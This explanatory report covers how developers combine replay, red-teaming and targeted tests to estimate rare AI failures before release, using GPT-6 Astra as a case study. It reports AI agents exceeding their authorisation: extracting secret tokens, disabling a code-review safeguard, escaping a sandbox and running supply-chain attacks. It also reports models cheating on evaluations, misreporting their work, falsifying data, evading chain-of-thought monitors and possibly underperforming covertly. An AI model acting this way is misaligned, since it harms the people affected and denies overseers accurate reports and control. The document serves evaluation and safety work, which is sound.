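### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

Jones and colleagues deal with rare inputs and rare outputs together. For each query in a small test set, they estimate the elicitation probability, which is the chance that the query produces the harmful behaviour. They then use the ten highest probabilities to forecast the highest probability in a much larger set of queries.

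The forecast relies on a regularity among the riskiest queries. If Q(n) is the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds, then −log Q(n) tends to shrink by a constant factor each time n grows tenfold. Suppose the riskiest query in 100 produces the failure once in 100 million attempts, and the riskiest in 1,000 produces it once in 10,000. The number of zeros has halved from eight to four. If the pattern continues, the riskiest query in 10,000 will produce the failure once in 100 attempts, and the riskiest in 100,000 will produce it about once in ten. A developer could therefore predict a serious failure from a test in which every query had a very low chance of producing it.

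To test this, Jones and colleagues had a version of Claude without the usual safety training write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. They used sets of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability in sets of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. Underestimates are the dangerous errors, and the forecast was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method.

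The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If this average covers the same forecasts as the 72% figure, the other 28% must have been off by a factor of more than 3,000 on average. A forecast that uses only ten queries is sensitive to which queries happen to be in the test set.

For speed, most of these experiments measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which a model could easily paraphrase. In a smaller test, the researchers sampled complete responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a keyword specific to the substance. The average error fell to a factor of about 1.5, and in 75% of cases the forecasts were right about whether any query would succeed more than half the time.

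The forecasts can also guide a red team. Jones and colleagues used them to predict whether a red team with a fixed budget would find a riskier query by buying many queries from a cheap model or fewer from a more expensive one. The forecasts were correct 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the option that was better more often. When the two options differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were correct 79% of the time.

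All of this assumes that later queries come from the same source as the test queries. Jones and colleagues did not study attackers who adapt to the model or users who find new uses for it. Their deployments were at most 1,000 times larger than their test sets. A year of ChatGPT traffic is about a million times larger than a test set of a million replayed messages, and nobody has checked whether the pattern holds that far.

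Angell and colleagues combined their own estimates with a similar forecast. They randomly split 7,725 paraphrased requests and used 30% to predict the worst risk among the other 70%. The predictions were accurate, but both groups contained paraphrases of the same 309 requests, so nearly every request in the 70% closely resembled one in the 30%. Real users will also make requests unlike any of these.

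### Accelerated testing of self-driving cars

Engineers have successfully combined search and sampling to test autonomous vehicles. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) built a simulation in which AI controls the surrounding vehicles and creates dangerous situations much more often than real drivers do. They wanted to avoid driving hundreds of millions of ordinary miles to encounter a few such situations.

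To train the surrounding vehicles, the researchers removed long stretches of sensible driving. According to Mcity, the University of Michigan's vehicle testing centre, they kept the moments that demand action, such as another driver running a red light. They then weighted the crashes to correct for the extra danger. If real drivers cut in dangerously once in 10,000 encounters and simulated drivers do so once in two, each resulting crash counts as 1/5,000 of a crash. The method made testing 1,000 to 100,000 times as efficient. The team also tried it with a real automated car on test tracks, using augmented reality to add the other traffic.

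To set these weights, researchers need to know how often real drivers take each action. *Nature Publication on simulated vehicles that reduce cost and time*, from the transport research centre CCAT, describes how sensors at intersections in Ann Arbor and Detroit record the type, speed and direction of every road user. A driver has only a few options at any moment, such as braking or changing lanes, so researchers can count how often people choose each one in a given situation.

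Nobody has a comparable model of what people write to a chatbot. Most long messages are unique, so u(x) can't be estimated by counting. A language model can assign a probability to any message by multiplying the probabilities of its words, but small errors compound. If the model overestimates each word's probability by 5%, a 100-word message gets a weight about 130 times too large.

People also regularly search for jailbreaks and post them online, whereas few drivers study a car's software to find and publicise manoeuvres that will make it crash. Even a perfect model of last month's chatbot messages could therefore give badly wrong weights for next month's.

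A crash is also easy to recognise, whereas a harmful response needs a grader. If the grader wrongly flags an ordinary message with a large weight, that one mistake can dominate the estimate.

With stratified sampling of recorded conversations, a developer doesn't need to know u(x) for every message, only the share of traffic in each group. That makes it the most practical of these methods for a developer with large logs. But it can sample only messages that someone has already sent, so it leaves out a red team's new attacks, which have no recorded frequency.

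### Do mild failures predict severe ones?

A developer could avoid estimating rare failures directly if common, mild ones reliably predicted them. The best evidence that they do is Sheahan and Carroll's finding that models rank similarly on WildChat and Petri. Across 11 models, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.973, where 1 would mean identical order.

If their first explanation is right and both tests reflect a general tendency towards safe behaviour, mild failures would be a useful guide to severe ones. Their more cautious explanation is that Petri's overall score mostly reflects ordinary faults, such as complying too readily, inventing facts or following instructions unreliably. If so, the agreement between the tests is hardly any evidence about severe failures.

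The correlation could also come partly from general progress. Newer models tended to do better on both tests, and any two tests on which scores improve from year to year will rank old and new models similarly. A stronger check would compare models released at about the same time and use only the Petri scenarios in which a model did something seriously harmful.

Bias in the judge seems a smaller problem. An OpenAI model graded the WildChat responses, and Sheahan and Carroll acknowledge that it may have favoured other OpenAI models. When they repeated the grading with o3, only five of 105 pairs of models changed order. But o3 is also an OpenAI model, so it could have the same bias.

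Rankings for individual failures are less consistent than overall rankings. When Sheahan and Carroll ranked OpenAI's models on each of 18 kinds of misbehaviour, the rankings from WildChat and real traffic had an average correlation of 0.57. Some of the difference is probably noise, since there were only five models. But a developer worried about biological weapons needs to know about that one failure, which a good average across many others could hide.

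Even the rates of related failures can move in opposite directions. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, violent wrongdoing became less common in real traffic, while hateful content and extremism became more common. A developer who used the rate of violent wrongdoing to predict the rate of extremism would have wrongly expected an improvement. If the rates of such similar failures don't move together, the rate of invented facts probably doesn't reliably predict whether a model would sabotage a power grid.

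### Failures that neither method reaches

When a red team finds a failure that is absent from past traffic, no one knows how much weight to give it in an estimate of the overall failure rate. Suppose a developer is about to let its assistant make bank transfers. A red team writes 500 fraudulent requests, and the assistant carries out ten of them. The failure rate on those requests is 2%, but the developer can't learn from this result or from past logs how often customers or criminals will send such requests. If one request in 1,000 is fraudulent and the red team's attempts are typical, the assistant will make 20 fraudulent transfers per million requests. If only one in 100,000 is fraudulent, it will make 0.2 per million.

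If a failure appears in neither the old conversations nor the search, it adds nothing to the estimate, and the results don't show that it is missing. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this can happen when a model gains a new affordance.

Some failures may be practically impossible to find by search. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code calculated from its input. Finding an input that produces a particular code would take more computing power than anyone has, but the probability of that code is easy to estimate by treating the codes as random. Wu and Hilton hope that methods based on a model's internal activity could estimate the risk of a failure without first producing an example.

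Wu and Hilton suggest using such methods on a model that behaves well in tests and waits for signs of real use before misbehaving. The developer would define a range of inputs wide enough to give every situation the model could meet after release some chance of being included, and then estimate whether any of them would lead to a catastrophe. So far, they have tested their methods only on models with up to four layers and failures one token long.

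## How should the methods be combined before a release?

Replay, red-teaming and targeted evaluations measure different things, so no formula can merge their results into one safety score. A developer can still use all three to decide whether to release a model if it specifies in advance, for each hazard, which result would stop the release.

### A procedure

1. List the hazards, with a rough severity and expected frequency for each. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) gives priority to risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy.
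2. Give each hazard the method whose result could change the decision. A clean replay shouldn't convince anyone that a determined attacker will fail, so replay can't settle that hazard.
3. Set a limit for each hazard before seeing any results, and write down what each result assumes.
4. Turn every red-team success into a targeted test and a search of recorded traffic.
5. Release the model in stages, with a safety review before each one.
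6. Compare the forecast rates with the real ones, and test again after any major change to the product.

*Declare and Justify* (2024) lists assumptions that evaluations rely on, such as that the evaluators have considered every relevant threat. Writing these assumptions down shows where a good result could be wrong. In *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour*, Chan suggests that researchers can also test how well they understand a model by predicting its evaluation results beforehand. If a red team expects to need a week and succeeds in an hour, the developer has misjudged its model and should doubt its other forecasts too.

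The methods help each other most in step 4. Suppose a red team finds that the candidate gives dangerous instructions when the request looks like a translation exercise. The developer can write several hundred variants, train on half of them, and test on the rest to see whether the fix also works on unfamiliar wordings. It can also search recorded conversations for similar translation requests and replay them with the candidate to see how often ordinary users come close to the weakness. Even if the search finds nothing, the attack still works for anyone who discovers it.

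OpenAI did something similar for GPT-6 Astra. It reran jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing, and half the prompts in its fixed jailbreak tests came from an attacker model that it had not used to generate training data.

Tests built from an older model's failures tend to make a new model look safer than it is. Suppose two models are equally safe, and each fails on its own random 1% of prompts. On a test that contains only the older model's failures, the older model would score 0% and the new one about 99%. To compare them fairly, the developer has to search equally hard for the new model's own failures.

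### A release with three hazards

A developer about to release a chat assistant and a coding agent might worry about three hazards. The assistant will probably fabricate facts in 250 of every 100,000 responses. A determined user might get it to help with a weapon. And the agent might do something destructive, such as wiping a customer's database, once in 10 million tasks. At 2 million tasks a day, that would happen once every five days on average.

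| Hazard | Replay | Red-teaming | Targeted evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | Estimates the rate, usually within a factor of two or three | Adds little, since everyone knows it happens | Finds conditions that make it worse, such as a broken search tool |
| Weapons help | Covers only what past users asked | Can prove that a way of getting help exists | Can show whether the help would be of any use |
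| Destructive action | Will probably miss the action, but can count the situations that lead to it | Can find those situations | Measures how often the agent fails in them |

For fabricated facts, a replay of 200,000 responses would contain about 500 cases, or 250 per 100,000, with a sampling error of about 9% in either direction. The simulation itself could be much further off. For GPT-5.4, the real rate in this category was 2.5 times OpenAI's forecast, and the same error here would mean a real rate of 625 per 100,000. A developer that can accept that rate can go ahead based on the replay, but one with a limit of 300 needs evidence from real traffic.

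A staged release can test the forecast quickly. Suppose the assistant writes ten million responses a day, and the developer has the new model write 1% of them. The first day would bring about 250 cases if the forecast was right and 625 if it was 2.5 times too low. Chance would move either number by only about 50. This test is acceptable because the harm is mild and the developer can switch back to the old model.

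The developer should account for replay's usual error when setting the alarm level. The median error in OpenAI's study was 1.5×. If forecasts are too low as often as too high, about a quarter of the real rates will be more than 1.5 times the forecast, so an alarm set at that level would go off for about five of 20 categories in a typical release.

To assess whether a model could help someone build weapons, the developer should start with a targeted evaluation of what the model can do without safeguards. *Declare and Justify* describes a common approach in which evaluators test for simpler abilities that a model would need first, and stop development or deployment if it has them. This works only if the simpler abilities appear far enough ahead of the dangerous one for evaluators to notice them in time.

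If the model could give an attacker real help, a red team should attack the complete product, including its filters. Suppose 20 experts work for two weeks and find one method that gets a usable answer. An attacker could reuse that method, even though ordinary users would almost never find it, so the developer should hold the release until it has fixed the weakness, tested variants and had the team search again. If the team then finds nothing, the developer knows only that these people failed in the time they had, so it would still need to limit who can use the dangerous capability and watch for new attacks.

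The destructive action is the hardest failure to detect. A replay of 100,000 agent tasks has a 99% chance of missing it, and a staged release would probably miss it too. If the developer gives the agent 1% of the tasks for two weeks and 10% for another two, the release will cover about 3.1 million tasks and have a 27% chance of revealing at least one destructive action. If none occurs, the rule of three implies that the true rate could still be almost one in a million, or about two destructive actions a day at full traffic.

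The methods can do better together. Suppose a red team notices that the agent sometimes deletes the wrong files when it can't find the ones it should delete. A search of 200,000 recorded tasks turns up ten in which an agent couldn't find its target, or one in 20,000. The developer then builds 5,000 versions of this situation, and the candidate deletes something it shouldn't in ten of them, or one in 500. The estimated rate of destructive actions is

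1/20,000 × 1/500 = 1/10,000,000

Each factor is based on ten cases, so the estimate's sampling error is about 2.4-fold in either direction. A plain replay would need 30 million tasks to have a 95% chance of producing the failure even once. However, the estimate covers only this one cause of destructive actions, and it assumes that the agent fails as often in the invented situations as in real ones.

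The developer can also reduce this hazard without predicting the agent's behaviour, by keeping backups and withholding permission to delete important data. Telling the agent when to get the user's approval helps too. In OpenAI's deliberately difficult tests of office work, a policy of this kind cut GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of destructive actions from 2.9% to zero. Its rate of unauthorised transactions fell from 38.0% to 7.4%, which is still high enough that such instructions would be a poor safeguard by themselves.

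### Why the scores should not be averaged

Suppose the developer scores each hazard by the share of clean results. The assistant scores 99.75% for fabricated facts and 99.98% for weapons help, where it refuses 4,999 of 5,000 attempts. The agent scores 99.99999% for avoiding destructive actions. The average of the three scores is 99.91%.

Now suppose a new version fabricates facts half as often but gives weapons help in five of 5,000 attempts. The average rises to 99.93%, even though each attempt to get weapons help is now five times as likely to succeed. Preventing thousands of mildly misleading answers can't compensate for helping someone commit a massacre.

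Weighting the scores by severity would help, but the developer would have to decide how many fabricated facts are as bad as one massacre and estimate how often attacks that nobody has tried yet will occur. Setting a separate limit for each severe hazard is simpler, and good results elsewhere can't make up for exceeding it.

The same problem arises within a single hazard. OpenAI's test with adaptive attackers counts the model as successful only if it resists every one of a set number of attempts. This is more relevant to severe failures than the average per attempt. GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of OpenAI's automated indirect prompt injections. But on 1,810 attacks from the security company Gray Swan, the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed was 8.5%, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The two tests used different attacks, so the way of counting explains only part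 of the gap between GPT-6 Astra's two results.

Setting a separate limit for each hazard makes it more likely that an acceptable model will fail a test. If a developer runs independent tests for 20 hazards, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, an acceptable model has a 64% chance of failing at least one. When a model fails a test for a mild hazard, the developer should therefore test a larger sample before deciding whether to cancel the release. If the hazard is catastrophic, the developer should delay the release until it understands the failure.

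### Passes that share a blind spot

It is tempting to treat each further test that a model passes as independent confirmation. Whether it is depends on how the tests' mistakes overlap:

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed)

Suppose two tests each miss 10% of failures. If their mistakes are independent, they miss 1% together. If the second test misses everything that the first one missed, they still miss 10% together. A well-chosen pair can do better than 1%, because each test may be strong where the other is weak.

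Whether the tests share a blind spot matters for a release decision. Suppose the developer initially thinks there is a 20% chance that the model has a certain severe failure, and that a model without the failure always passes. Two passes reduce that chance to about 0.25% if the tests are independent, but only to 2.4% if they share a blind spot.

Different tests can miss the same failure, and a shared grader is one likely cause. If the same language model grades the replay and the red team's transcripts, a deception that it can't detect will pass both. Simulated tools are another cause, since the model being tested may detect implausible results in both a replay and an artificial scenario, and behave well in both. All the tests also depend on the same list of hazards, so they may all miss a danger that nobody thought of.

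Models can also cheat on the tests. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model the institute tested for cheating tried to cheat, and that the models did not reliably report doing so. A model may seem to have a skill when it has only exploited a loophole in the task, and a second test with the same loophole would produce the same false result.

A developer can measure how much the tests' blind spots overlap by planting failures and checking which tests catch them. Two tests that each miss 10% of 300 planted failures would both miss about three if their misses were independent, and about 30 if they had the same blind spot. In a similar exercise, OpenAI told GPT-6 Astra to secretly carry out some sabotage, such as disabling monitoring, while doing a normal coding task. It removed the secret instruction from the record before other models reviewed it. Astra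 was much better than GPT-5.6 Sol at evading monitors that read only its chain of thought, but almost none of the sabotage escaped a sensitive monitor that could also see what the model did.

This suggests that reading actions and reading reasoning are different enough to be worth combining, at least for catching sabotage that people thought to plant. The same may not be true for failures that nobody foresaw.

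### GPT-6 Astra: misuse

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes two ways GPT-6 Astra could cause severe cyber harm: attackers could use it, or it could take harmful actions that nobody authorised.

Capability tests gave a clear result for misuse. In one test, Astra built a chain of exploits that broke out of a browser's protected environment and ran commands on the computer when the browser opened an HTML file. OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached Critical, the higher of the two capability levels in its framework. The framework requires strong safeguards at that level.

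Later evidence from outside OpenAI is consistent with this. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a test in which models had to take over part of a simulated company network with realistic defences and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429.

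AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, no security staff were defending the network, and a configuration mistake gave the models an easier start than AISI intended. AISI also did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker. The result is therefore not an estimate of the chance that a real attack with the released product would succeed. But it does show, as replaying employees' coding tasks could not, that a developer can't rely on the model being unable to do harm and must test its safeguards and access limits instead.

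### GPT-6 Astra: unauthorised actions

For unauthorised actions, OpenAI's evidence was a replay of 54,218 internal coding tasks. It produced 34 serious flags for Astra (0.063%) and 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol (0.135%), so Astra's rate was 53% lower. If the flags are independent, the 95% interval for that reduction is about 30% to 69%, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

The flagged actions were serious but not catastrophic. When a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, it extracted a secret token from a running service and used it to read Slack messages. In another case, it changed a safeguard that allowed only reviewed code into production, then tried to deploy an unreviewed branch. Astra was flagged more often than Sol for searching for credentials, though less often overall.

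Neither model had a flag at the most serious level, so the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3/54,218, or about 1 in 18,000 tasks. At the invented agent's 2 million tasks a day, that would allow about 110 such actions daily. If the monitor catches only half the cases, the bound doubles. OpenAI says the results are most useful for judging the risk of internal use, because customers use the model differently.

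Evaluation awareness makes the comparison harder to interpret. Astra's reasoning showed signs that it suspected a test in 9.6% of the replayed tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. OpenAI therefore repeated the comparison on only the tasks where neither model's reasoning showed such signs, and Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This check is sensible, but it can't rule out suspicions that the models didn't write down.

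AISI found the opposite ranking in a harder setting. It gave models difficult cybersecurity challenges in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to be on by accident. Other language models simulated every tool and website, so the agents couldn't reach any real system. The developer's cyber classifiers were off. Some runs ended in a supply-chain attack, which puts malicious code into software that others rely on. Astra completed one in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

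OpenAI's system card gives a different count for this evaluation. Astra showed the behaviour in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 (0.4%) when they ruled it out more explicitly. Neither the card nor Help Net Security explains how these figures relate to the 29.2%. AISI was still running follow-up experiments when OpenAI published the card on 3 September, and it published its own findings on 28 September, so the 29.2% may come from different runs or a different version of the test. Sampling error can't explain the gap, because the 95% interval for the 12% rate is about 9% to 15%. The two rates shouldn't be pooled, and neither measures how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

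A single instruction cut the number of cases from 60 to 2, which suggests a simple precaution for anyone using the model as an agent. But 2 in 500 is still far too many for an attack on software used by thousands of companies.

Astra often asked for permission before attacking, while the two older models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes took this as approval even though it had recognised the reply as automated. Greater skill may explain part of the higher attack rate, because a model has to be able as well as willing to complete a supply-chain attack.

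Astra also often considered that the environment might be simulated, and sometimes noticed inaccuracies in it. The result is much less worrying if Astra attacks only when it correctly recognises a simulation. OpenAI's card warns against relying on that assumption, because models from other developers had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before acting outside their limits.

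The replay is therefore good evidence that Astra behaves better than Sol in OpenAI's everyday coding work, and AISI's test is good evidence that it can behave worse on very hard security tasks. Before combining the two results, a developer would need to know how often customers will give Astra such tasks, and nobody has measured this.

### What the other Astra tests add

Some of the largest improvements were in OpenAI's own tests. In one, the models faced extremely difficult hacking challenges, with a tempting target planted outside the assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on that target in 55.4% of runs, and Astra in none. In another, a simulated message board carried instructions to do things such as disclose private information. Sol followed them in 52% of runs, and Astra in none.

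*OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a post on LessWrong, points out that these tests resemble the Hugging Face incident, and that the improvement was much smaller in realistic work, at two to three times. That range fits OpenAI's figures for agents with the approval policy, where the rate of misaligned outcomes fell from 8.0% to 3.0%. Without the policy, the rate fell from 18.8% to 3.4%, a factor of about 5.5.

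OpenAI replies that it did not build training environments to target the hacking test, although it did penalise cheating in other tasks. The pattern is consistent with training that worked best on the kinds of failure OpenAI already knew about. A developer that designs its tests and fixes around the same incident may overestimate how widely the fixes work, even if it does not train directly on the tests.

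Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and sabotage, had three days to test a near-final version of Astra. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. When the prompt explained the harm that inaccurate data would cause, Astra falsified no labels in 20,000 runs.

Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction, because the testing period was short and the model often mentioned being evaluated. It did so in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting, against 27.7% for GPT-5.5, and in 50.6% at the maximum setting. More runs of the same kind wouldn't have changed this conclusion, because they wouldn't have made the scenarios more believable.

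The fall in monitorability, meaning how well monitors can detect misbehaviour from what a model writes and does, affects nearly all of this evidence. OpenAI found that Astra wrote shorter chains of thought that often left out what a monitor needed. Astra was also much better at controlling its reasoning text when asked. Among chains of thought of roughly 1,000 tokens, it followed instructions about what its reasoning should look like in 60.9% of cases. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 16.1% and GPT-5.5 in only 1.7%. When told not to think about a trivia question, Astra wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and still gave the right answer.

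OpenAI judged misalignment in the coding replay from the chain of thought, so some of the drop in flags could come from Astra's reasoning being less revealing. Astra had 47% as many flags as Sol, so to explain the whole drop, the monitor would have to catch Astra's serious actions only 47% as often as Sol's. That seems unlikely for a deleted file or a disabled safeguard, which a monitor can see in the agent's actions, but it is more plausible for subtle deception.

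The LessWrong post *GPT-6 Astra* argues that OpenAI isn't justified in treating some of the model's better-looking behaviour as good news instead of a warning sign. OpenAI's findings are consistent with both readings. It found no evidence that Astra can hide complex reasoning inside unrelated text, and monitors that saw only the model's actions did better with Astra than with Sol. But the newsletter Transformer reports that OpenAI also wrote that it "would likely be unable to catch it" if the model tried to underperform covertly.

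OpenAI says it was confident in releasing Astra despite the fall in monitorability because the model followed restrictions more closely in its alignment tests. This argument would be stronger if the two sources of evidence were independent, but the fall in monitorability makes the alignment tests less reliable.

### Checks after release

OpenAI added misalignment monitoring to all use of Astra with tools, inside and outside the company. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the company's expanded internal system starts with probes of a model's internal activity. Reviewer models then examine the model's reasoning and tool use, and investigative agents can read the full transcript. The probes are valuable because they don't depend on what the model writes.

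OpenAI replayed the recorded Hugging Face incident through this system. In the replay, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. Developers should run this kind of test on every known incident, but the engineers knew about this attack when they built the system, so the result is weak evidence of how it would handle new attacks.

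A live case in September is more informative. A model reached the internet during training, the system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that OpenAI stopped the training run about two and a half hours after that. In that time, the invented agent would complete more than 200,000 tasks at full traffic, but only about 2,000 in a 1% release. Early release stages are useful mainly because they limit the damage while people work out what an alert means.

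AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* recommends further tests of a released system after significant changes, such as a major update or a new feature. A new tool can make earlier results obsolete even if the model stays the same.

### Why OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September 2026, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its scope and authorisation, and on how it told users about its work (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*).

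According to Mint, in internal tests the model sometimes carried on without asking permission, used external tools when this was unsafe, and did not accurately tell users what it had done. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that it behaved more deceptively than its predecessor. OpenAI has given no failure rates, so outsiders can't tell how large the differences were or whether replay, red-teaming or targeted tests revealed them.

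The model was less "lazy" than earlier ones when a task became difficult, but Jain described a trade-off between this persistence and staying within scope. An average of the two scores might have shown no change, or even an improvement. OpenAI instead treated staying within scope as a requirement that better persistence couldn't offset, which is consistent with the procedure recommended above for severe hazards.

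### Official and company schemes

Official schemes also combine several kinds of test. ARIA, a programme of the US standards agency NIST, uses model testing, red-teaming and field testing. Unlike replay, field testing includes real people reacting to the new system.

Legal requirements increasingly shape what developers must document. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework that explains how its practices fit California's frontier AI law and the Code of Practice under the EU's AI Act. The framework covers models OpenAI has released and, in some cases, models it uses only internally, where the risk is that a model gets around human oversight. Covering internal use is important because an agent can cause harm before its public release, as happened in the Hugging Face incident.

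According to its November 2026 post *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI divides a model's progress into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before the model moves to the next stage. During research, the company relies mostly on sandboxes and monitoring because it can't yet trust the model's alignment. It also has teams of its strongest models try to break out of the sandboxes. As the model gains wider access, the company relies more on alignment and on controls built into the product.

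A safety case could bring all this evidence together. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety Cases for Frontier AI* notes that aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases, and suggests them for company policy and government regulation.

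For the invented agent, the main claim might be that destructive actions will happen less than once a year. The developer would need to support this with an estimate of how often risky situations arise, a failure rate in those situations, and evidence that the backups work. Readers could then see that the first two numbers cover only known situations, and whether three apparently separate results all depended on the same grader.

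OpenAI proposed guidelines on 29 September 2026 that move towards safety cases. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines rely on alignment training, containment and monitoring. Developers would track whether models recognise tests and set levels at which training must stop. Automated graders used in training would not see the chain of thought, so that the model doesn't learn to write reasoning just to score well.

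These guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or external deployment, so they don't settle what evidence a release needs. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepts that it is hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation. By November, it said its new processes included safety cases.

A later proposal deals more directly with the methods' shared blind spots. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that OpenAI wants the industry to agree on limits to how capable models may become before safeguards improve. The first limit would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. This makes sense as an early requirement, because replay, red-teaming and checks after release all become less reliable when graders can't follow what a model is doing.

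### Cost, private data and self-grading

Testing this much can be expensive and slow. In AISI's network test, for example, a thousand runs like Astra's would cost about $429,000, and each would take almost two days. Developers can run them in parallel, but experts still have to study the transcripts. Developers can save money by dropping tests that can't change the decision. In the invented release, enlarging the replay from 200,000 to a million responses would reduce the sampling error for fabricated facts from 9% to 4%, but it wouldn't reduce a simulation error of 50% or more. AISI has released an open-source tool, optstop, to help evaluators decide where to use their computing power.

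Privacy is a harder problem, because the best replay data consists of people's private conversations, which a developer can't simply hand to outsiders. OpenAI acknowledges that this gives developers better access than external auditors, and says that better public datasets could narrow the gap. A developer could also let auditors run their own graders inside its systems and take away only the totals. Auditors would then not have to rely on the developer's graders, but they would still need a way to check that the sample was complete.

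The most serious objection is that developers choose the hazards, graders and limits for evaluating their own systems, and they earn money from releasing them. Registering forecasts in advance makes it harder to adjust the results, but a developer can still leave out an awkward hazard.

Outside tests are the best available answer. AISI argues that independent evaluations complement a developer's own by giving a fuller picture of capabilities, safeguards and risks. The testing of Astra supports this. AISI's supply-chain test revealed a weakness that OpenAI's more favourable results did not suggest, and OpenAI included AISI's early findings in its system card. But outside testers depend on the developer for time and access. Apollo had three days with Astra, and could not compare Astra's test awareness with GPT-5.6 Sol's because it had no access to Sol's chain of thought.

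Competition can also lead a developer to weaken its limits. OpenAI has cited the competitive disadvantage of pausing its most capable models in September as a reason for common standards. Without them, a company that stops a release because of a failed test may lose customers to a rival that never ran the test.
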